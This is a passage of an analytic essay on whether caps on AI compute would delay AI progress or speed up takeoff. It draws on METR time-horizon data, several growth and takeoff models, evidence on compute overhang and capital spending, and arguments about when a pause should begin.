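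So far, progress has been much faster than either forecast. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of models released since 2023 was doubling about every 131 days. It published a further update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

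A one-week horizon is two doublings short of one month. On the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months and reached one month in 2029, AI would have reached one week no earlier than late 2027. It has therefore reached a one-week horizon at least a year ahead of the forecast that assumed no slowdown. At the current pace, it would reach one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins.

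This casts doubt on the strict link between the two growth rates. If the link were strict, compute growth would have had to nearly double for the doubling time to fall from seven months to 3.6, but METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain the similar acceleration at Anthropic. This evidence doesn't directly test what happens when compute growth slows, because it hasn't slowed yet.

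Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up growth. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

Part of the acceleration could also come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range, so this can't explain the recent growth from hours to a week.

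The latest horizons are also less certain than the earlier ones. In May, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The newer suite has longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Even so, the measurement error would have to be very large to be consistent with a forecast of 2033. AI's own contribution to research, which the main model leaves out, probably explains much of the discrepancy.

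### Adding researchers to the model

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let research labor L contribute to algorithmic progress, with a weight α, while experiment compute gets the remaining 1 − α. The growth of the horizon becomes

g_Y = γ[(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α))·g + (λ/β)·α·g_L].

If λ/β = 1, α = 1/2, and labor grows at the same rate g as compute did before the restriction, the bracket is initially 1.5g + 0.5g = 2g. If a government then halves compute growth and labor growth stays the same, the bracket falls to 0.75g + 0.5g = 1.25g. Progress therefore slows by less than half, to 62.5% of its former speed.

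The table repeats this calculation for other rates of labor growth. It sets the speed in the example before the restriction at 100%.

| Growth of research labor | Speed without the restriction | Speed with compute growth halved | Share of speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 37.5% | 50% |
| As fast as compute did | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Twice as fast | 125% | 87.5% | 30% |
| Four times as fast | 175% | 137.5% | 21% |

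The restriction removes the same 37.5 percentage points in every row, but they matter less as labor growth speeds up. In the last row, AI progresses faster under the restriction than it did before. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, that row would require labor to grow 256-fold a year. No human workforce can grow that fast, and AI labor could probably do so only in a short burst.

With human researchers, the correction is small. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI of α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95, and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor has a large weight in this version, but it grows too slowly to change the result much.

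The table also treats labor as independent of compute, although AI researchers run on chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of copies grows with both the number of chips and software efficiency, so that g_L = g + g_A. With the table's values of λ/β and α, g_A = g/2 + (g + g_A)/2, so g_A = 2g. The horizon then grows at 3γg, and halving compute growth still halves the horizon's growth rate.

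AI labor therefore weakens a restriction in the long run only if it grows for reasons other than the number of copies, such as the copies becoming better at choosing experiments. If α·λ/β reaches 1, the equation has no steady solution, and a software intelligence explosion becomes possible. The estimates for OpenAI put this value at about 0.64, but they are based only on the number of researchers, not on how good they are.

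At the pace METR measured in November, going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks (about 2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months. If halving compute growth halves the speed of progress, it takes 41 months, a delay of 20 months. If progress continues at 62.5% of the original speed, it takes 32 months, a delay of 12. Both figures are before subtracting the time it takes for algorithmic progress to slow down. These delays are much shorter than the four to seven years in the original forecasts because the timeline without restrictions is now much shorter.

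### Models of timelines and takeoff

Davidson's full takeoff model (2023) gives AI labor a larger role. It divides chip and software research into many tasks, and training with more effective compute lets AI take over more of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2040 with its original settings and much earlier with newer data.

In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year during takeoff, with 0.3 coming from higher spending, 0.2 from cheaper chips and 0.8 from better algorithms. With a difficulty gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts 2.7 years. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, takeoff would last 4.4 years (3.5/0.8). If the freeze also halved algorithmic progress by restricting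 experiments, takeoff would last almost nine years, so the lost experiments could matter more than the lost training compute.

The start date of the freeze also matters. In Davidson's median forecast, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, but about every ten weeks when it is one year away.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI development in a similar way but adds an economy in which investment responds to what AI can do. A restriction on compute would slow automation and therefore economic growth. This would leave less to invest in AI, which could add to the initial delay. Users can test such policies in an online version. The model's median settings give AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project, which also notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model well the period after AI fully automates AI research.

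The AI Futures Model focuses on that period. Its inputs are training compute, experiment compute, coding labor and research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labor matters less and less once a company has more code than it can test, but research taste keeps helping because it lets the company learn more from each experiment.

The group's comparison with its previous model gives a rough idea of how much compute affects the forecast date for full automation of coding. Assuming slower growth in both compute and human labor made the date about a year later, and adding experiment compute as an input made it about another year later. These changes altered the forecast's assumptions but did not simulate a policy. Other modeling choices can matter more, as when Kokotajlo replaced an accelerating time-horizon trend with a plain exponential and his date became five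 years later, 2034.

Takeoff speed depends mainly on whether better research taste can speed up its own improvement without more chips. In the median case it can't, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations each doubling takes less time than the last. A freeze on compute should therefore lengthen takeoff considerably in most simulations but much less in that 38%. Some takeoffs last only months, while others stall until the company gets more chips.

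Restrictions seem to delay AI progress least when timelines are short. Each doubling takes less than about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which AI automates coding in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff is real, since a later takeoff could also be very fast if large stocks of chips had built up by then.

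The group has revised the model twice since. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched their estimate, based on METR's report, that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Those simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A restriction that doubled the time remaining until that date would add only a few months.

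In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues used the model to examine a rule that leaves a company only 5% of its compute for capabilities research once AI has automated coding. They assumed that the company's safety research would add as much to capabilities as another 5% of its compute would. They found that a constant share like this gains most of its time while AI is still relatively less capable. They would rather gain that time later, when smarter AI could help with safety. The labor calculation suggests that this happens because the same cut in compute slows progress by a smaller proportion as AI labor grows faster.

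| Model | Main inputs | How compute and labor combine | Arrival date if compute is cut | Takeoff if compute is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, main version | Training and experiment compute | Labor has no separate effect | One-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, under OpenAI's plan | Takes twice as long between any two horizons if compute growth halves |
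| Davidson's full takeoff model | Spending, chip prices, software, automated tasks | AI takes over research tasks but still needs compute for experiments | Later than the original 2040 | 4.4 years instead of 2.7 if training compute stops growing, or almost nine if algorithmic progress also halves |
| *GATE* | Investment, compute, software, automation | AI takes over tasks, and investment responds | Later than 2034, by an amount that depends on the settings | Longer, but less reliable after full automation |
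| AI Futures Model | Training and experiment compute, coding labor, research taste | Better taste gets more from each experiment | About a year later with slower growth in compute and labor | Longer in most simulations, with less effect in the 38% where taste alone can accelerate progress |

Compute restrictions could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe even if they barely delay AI progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research doesn't change when capabilities arrive, but in the baseline case it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures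 depend on an assumed return to safety research that nobody has measured.

### What would settle the disagreement

The models differ mainly in how far they assume AI researchers can make up for missing experiment compute. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's twofold speed-up already rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because labor growth accelerated while compute growth did not. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's experiment compute also grew, which would weaken this conclusion. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear later, particularly if many new algorithms work only at a larger scale.

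More disclosure would help but might not be enough. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen the internal data remain quite uncertain.

A company could learn more from an experiment that gave the same AI researchers the same problem with different amounts of compute and compared their progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, a team with a quarter of the usual experiment compute would progress at 54% of the normal speed. If progress depended only on experiments and was proportional to them, the figure would be 25%. A difference that large should be visible even in noisy results. The experiment would reveal less about ideas that work only in frontier-sized runs.

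Export controls provide a rougher test. If the American rule on remote access to chips halves the compute growth of some Chinese companies in 2027, researchers can compare their progress before and after. If the time horizon of a company's models now doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year. Halving compute growth should reduce that to 3.2-fold if progress slows in strict proportion, or to 4.2-fold if progress continues at 62.5% of its former speed. Measurements of week-long tasks may be too imprecise to distinguish these two results after one year. The comparison would also have to account for distillation from American models.

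## How restrictions can change takeoff speed

These forecasts of delay assume that a restriction stays in force. If a government suddenly lifts it or a developer gets around it, much of the lost progress may happen at once. A temporary restriction could therefore make takeoff both later and faster, which is a common argument against pausing AI.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a treaty keeps the largest training run at today's size for three years. Meanwhile, the world's stock of chips doubles every year, reaching 2^3 = 8 times its present size, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, reaching 3^3 = 27 times its present level. When the treaty ends, a developer that uses the same share of the world's chips as before can train a model with 8 × 27 = 216 times the effective compute of today's largest run.

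Only the eightfold surplus of chips is a compute overhang. Developers who kept training models at the permitted size benefited from better algorithms each year, so their first uncapped run has only 8 times the effective compute of their last capped one. The jump is 216-fold only if nobody trained frontier models while the cap was in place.

| Policy during the three years | Chips | Algorithms | Effective compute at release | Jump from the last capped run |
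|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest run | 8 times | 27 times | 216 times | 8 times |
| Same cap, chip stock frozen | Unchanged | 27 times | 27 times | None |
| Same cap, algorithmic progress halved | 8 times | 5.2 times | 42 times | 8 times |
| All three | Unchanged | 5.2 times | 5.2 times | None |

Halving algorithmic progress here means slowing it from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, which might happen if the treaty also limited experiments. A freeze on chip production would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat by itself, because researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips with everyone else. The freeze prevents the overhang, but it seriously harms people who want chips for harmless purposes.

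Davidson's median gap between his lower and upper levels of automation is 3.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which takes 4.5 years to cross at sixfold growth a year. If a complete pause holds developers at the lower level for three years and they then catch up fully through a jump in effective compute, they cross the gap within 1.5 years of the pause ending and reach the upper level on the same date as they would have without the pause. If they resume at the old rate without a jump, the crossing still takes 4.5 years and ends three years later.

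AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that the truth is somewhere between these two cases. Companies are unlikely to catch up fully, partly because a company will do better at a 10^28 FLOP training run if it did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. A company under a cap also earns less, attracts fewer researchers and has weaker AI tools to help them.

A jump also occurs only if the cap ends suddenly or someone evades it. A court could strike the cap down, a legislature could let it expire, or a foreign breakthrough could frighten a government into repealing it. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap gradually instead. In the example, if after the first three years the cap rose fourfold each year while the chip stock kept doubling, developers would absorb the eightfold surplus over another three years.

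Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in the history of other technologies and found none (*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*). A reader of the AI Impacts blog gave a good reason not to rely on this finding. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, but AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause.

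### Before and after spending reaches its ceiling

Lukas Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, argues that the effect of a cap depends on when transformative AI arrives. He distinguishes two phases. During the ramp-up, training runs grow because developers spend more on them and chips get cheaper. Once the leading developer is spending as much as it is willing to, runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper, so growth is slower.

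Large training runs today can make a later takeoff slower only if AI becomes transformative after developers have finished ramping up their spending. They would then have no spare money for bigger runs when transformative AI arrives. A cap that postponed the ramp-up could leave them with a lot of spare money at that point, when a sudden increase in spending would be most dangerous. But if transformative AI arrives during the ramp-up, developers can increase their spending sharply with or without an earlier cap, so faster progress now mostly brings the danger forward.

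Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are still increasing their capital spending at the end of 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their guidance for all of 2026 is $720–740 billion, and the analysts' consensus for 2027 is $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

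That forecast implies growth of about 42%, half the recent rate, and other signs also suggest that a ceiling is near. The four companies' free cash flow over the past twelve months was 70% lower than a year earlier. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* finds that OpenAI's compute commitments will peak in 2027 at more than twice its planned revenue. Investors are also demanding more compensation for the risk of lending. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026.

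Physical limits on compute growth are also close. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) predicts that AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, after which compute can't keep growing at the current rate.

If the four companies spent 65% of the $1.04 trillion on H100s at $26,000 each, the chips would draw about 18 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of 18 large nuclear reactors. The real figure would differ because servers and networks also cost money and newer chips use more power. But utilities would struggle to add that much power every year, let alone double it.

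Single training runs are much further from the ceiling. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending would pay for a run of about 70 times 10^26 FLOP. The company would have to stop serving customers to do this, but the surplus exists even without a cap.

2026 looks like the late part of the ramp-up in spending. If transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, Gloor's argument suggests that a cap would mostly delay it. If it arrives after 2035, total spending will probably have levelled off, and a cap that ended shortly before it arrived could make takeoff faster.

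Gloor favors restrictions anyway, because nobody can be confident that the later case is the right one. He thinks slowing down too late is a mistake that can't be undone, while slowing down too early may do little harm, since anyone who evades the cap can't yet build anything catastrophic. He would also let an expert commission authorize larger training runs it considers safe and important.

### A model in which pausing backfires

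*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, examines how much room for improvement remains when takeoff begins. It defines takeoff speed as the maximum rate at which capability rises once AI can do nearly all cognitive work. The model works as follows:

1. Capability is the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency.
2. Each of the three has a fixed amount of room left, and before takeoff developers use up the same percentage of what remains of each every year.
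3. Takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, equivalent to 10^36 FLOP. The basic rate at which developers use up the remaining room then rises a hundredfold, and software improves fastest because nobody has to build anything.
4. In the fuller version, software progress during takeoff also rises with the fourth root of investment. A hundred times the investment lets a company run ten times as many AI researchers after training, and because they duplicate each other's work, they get only 3.2 times as much done.

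The post then triples the rate at which developers use up the room for investment before takeoff. Maximum takeoff speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the fourth step, and from 24 to 52 with it. In the second case, capability doubles about every two days instead of every four and a half. The post treats these figures as illustrations and puts more weight on the relative change.

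The smaller increase follows from the fixed starting point. If developers reach that point by spending more, they need less software progress to get there, so more software progress is left for the takeoff. A pause in software research has a similar effect if investment continues. The larger increase depends on the number of AI researchers, which the post acknowledges it may greatly overestimate. If models use more compute for each task, fewer copies can run.

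Extra early investment doesn't change takeoff speed if timelines are long enough for investment to reach its maximum before takeoff anyway. It only gives people more time to study capable models. This is more favorable to caps than Gloor's account, in which larger runs now could slow a late takeoff.

In the model, the pauses that might backfire are pauses in software research, although the title suggests that any pause might. By the same logic, a cap on training compute that lasted until takeoff would reduce its maximum speed, because developers would need better software to reach the starting point and would have less left to discover. This result depends on the assumption that AI researchers run only on the cluster that trained them. If chips had piled up elsewhere during the cap, a company could use them to run many more copies, which might cancel the reduction in speed.

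A commenter, apparently Davidson, disputes the model's assumption that room for investment is fixed. The commenter argues that this room doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so spending quickly today gives it less time to grow. This favors the opposite of the policy the model supports for short timelines. Another commenter replies that technical limits determine takeoff speed only if nobody is in control, and that a coordinated pause might help establish control. The post is the product of 33 hours of work and includes a warning that it may be wrong in important ways.

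### Using a limited amount of delay

If governments can delay AI by only a year or so in total, they have to choose when to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the case for a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous. Safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, and a country with a two-year lead can pause for almost two years without losing it. It is hard to know when that moment has come and how large the lead is.

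*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models this choice. Bostrom assumes that safety work advances very fast for weeks or months once researchers have the real system, fairly fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some scenarios it is better to develop the system sooner so that this work can begin. But he counts only the interests of people alive today, so the about 62 million deaths in each year of waiting, which a successful superintelligence might have prevented, count against delay. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay.

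Davidson tentatively prefers an international pause in two years over a pause now. He thinks a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AI can help a lot with the problems the pause is meant to solve, and that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

Compute caps are poorly suited to a late pause, however, because they hold for less time when the danger is close. Suppose a dangerous capability needs m times the compute of the largest current run. In the illustrative model, freezing the size of that run delays the capability by

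ln m × [1/ln a − 1/(ln a + ln f)] years.

With a = 6 and f = 4, a cap that starts early, when the capability needs 100 times the compute of the current run, delays it by about 13 months. A cap that starts late, when the capability needs only twice the compute of the current run, delays it by two months, because better algorithms soon close the gap. For the late cap to be as valuable as the early one, each month of delay it provides would have to be worth 6.6 times as much. Davidson's factor of ten would be enough, but not if the late cap had only an even chance of starting in time, which would halve its expected value.

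Gloor likewise concludes that nobody can stay at the edge of danger indefinitely by restricting compute alone. But a short pause leaves little time for an overhang to build up. In the earlier example, effective compute would grow 2.4-fold during six months without training, compared with 216-fold over three years.

Political support may also weaken as AI improves. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) expects human-level AI to be so profitable that companies will lobby hard to keep developing it. He also expects it to help capability research more than safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure. He concedes that mass unemployment could push the public strongly towards supporting a pause.

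In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace disputes the idea that there is a fixed budget of delay. She argues that governments can't stop AI development the moment they decide to, and that a first pause would build the machinery for later ones and show that pausing is possible. One commenter answered that the Covid-19 restrictions may have made people less willing to accept such measures again. Bostrom similarly worries that an early pause will look pointless and discredit later calls for one.

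Others argued that the American government can act fast, citing the export controls it had just imposed on Anthropic's newest models. One estimated that simply telling the big American companies to stop would achieve 80% of a pause. That seems plausible for companies subject to American law, but an agreement with China would take much longer.

A call for an early pause may also produce only a partial one. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky worried that some countries might pause while others continued. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It wants a pause mechanism to be agreed before AI can fully automate its own development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, but no one yet has a way to verify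 that rivals have stopped.

The case for waiting to pause is strongest when a country pauses alone, because pausing uses up its lead. An international pause isn't limited by one country's lead, and an early one could make a second more likely. Preparations need to start just as early for a late pause, because it would have to begin within weeks.
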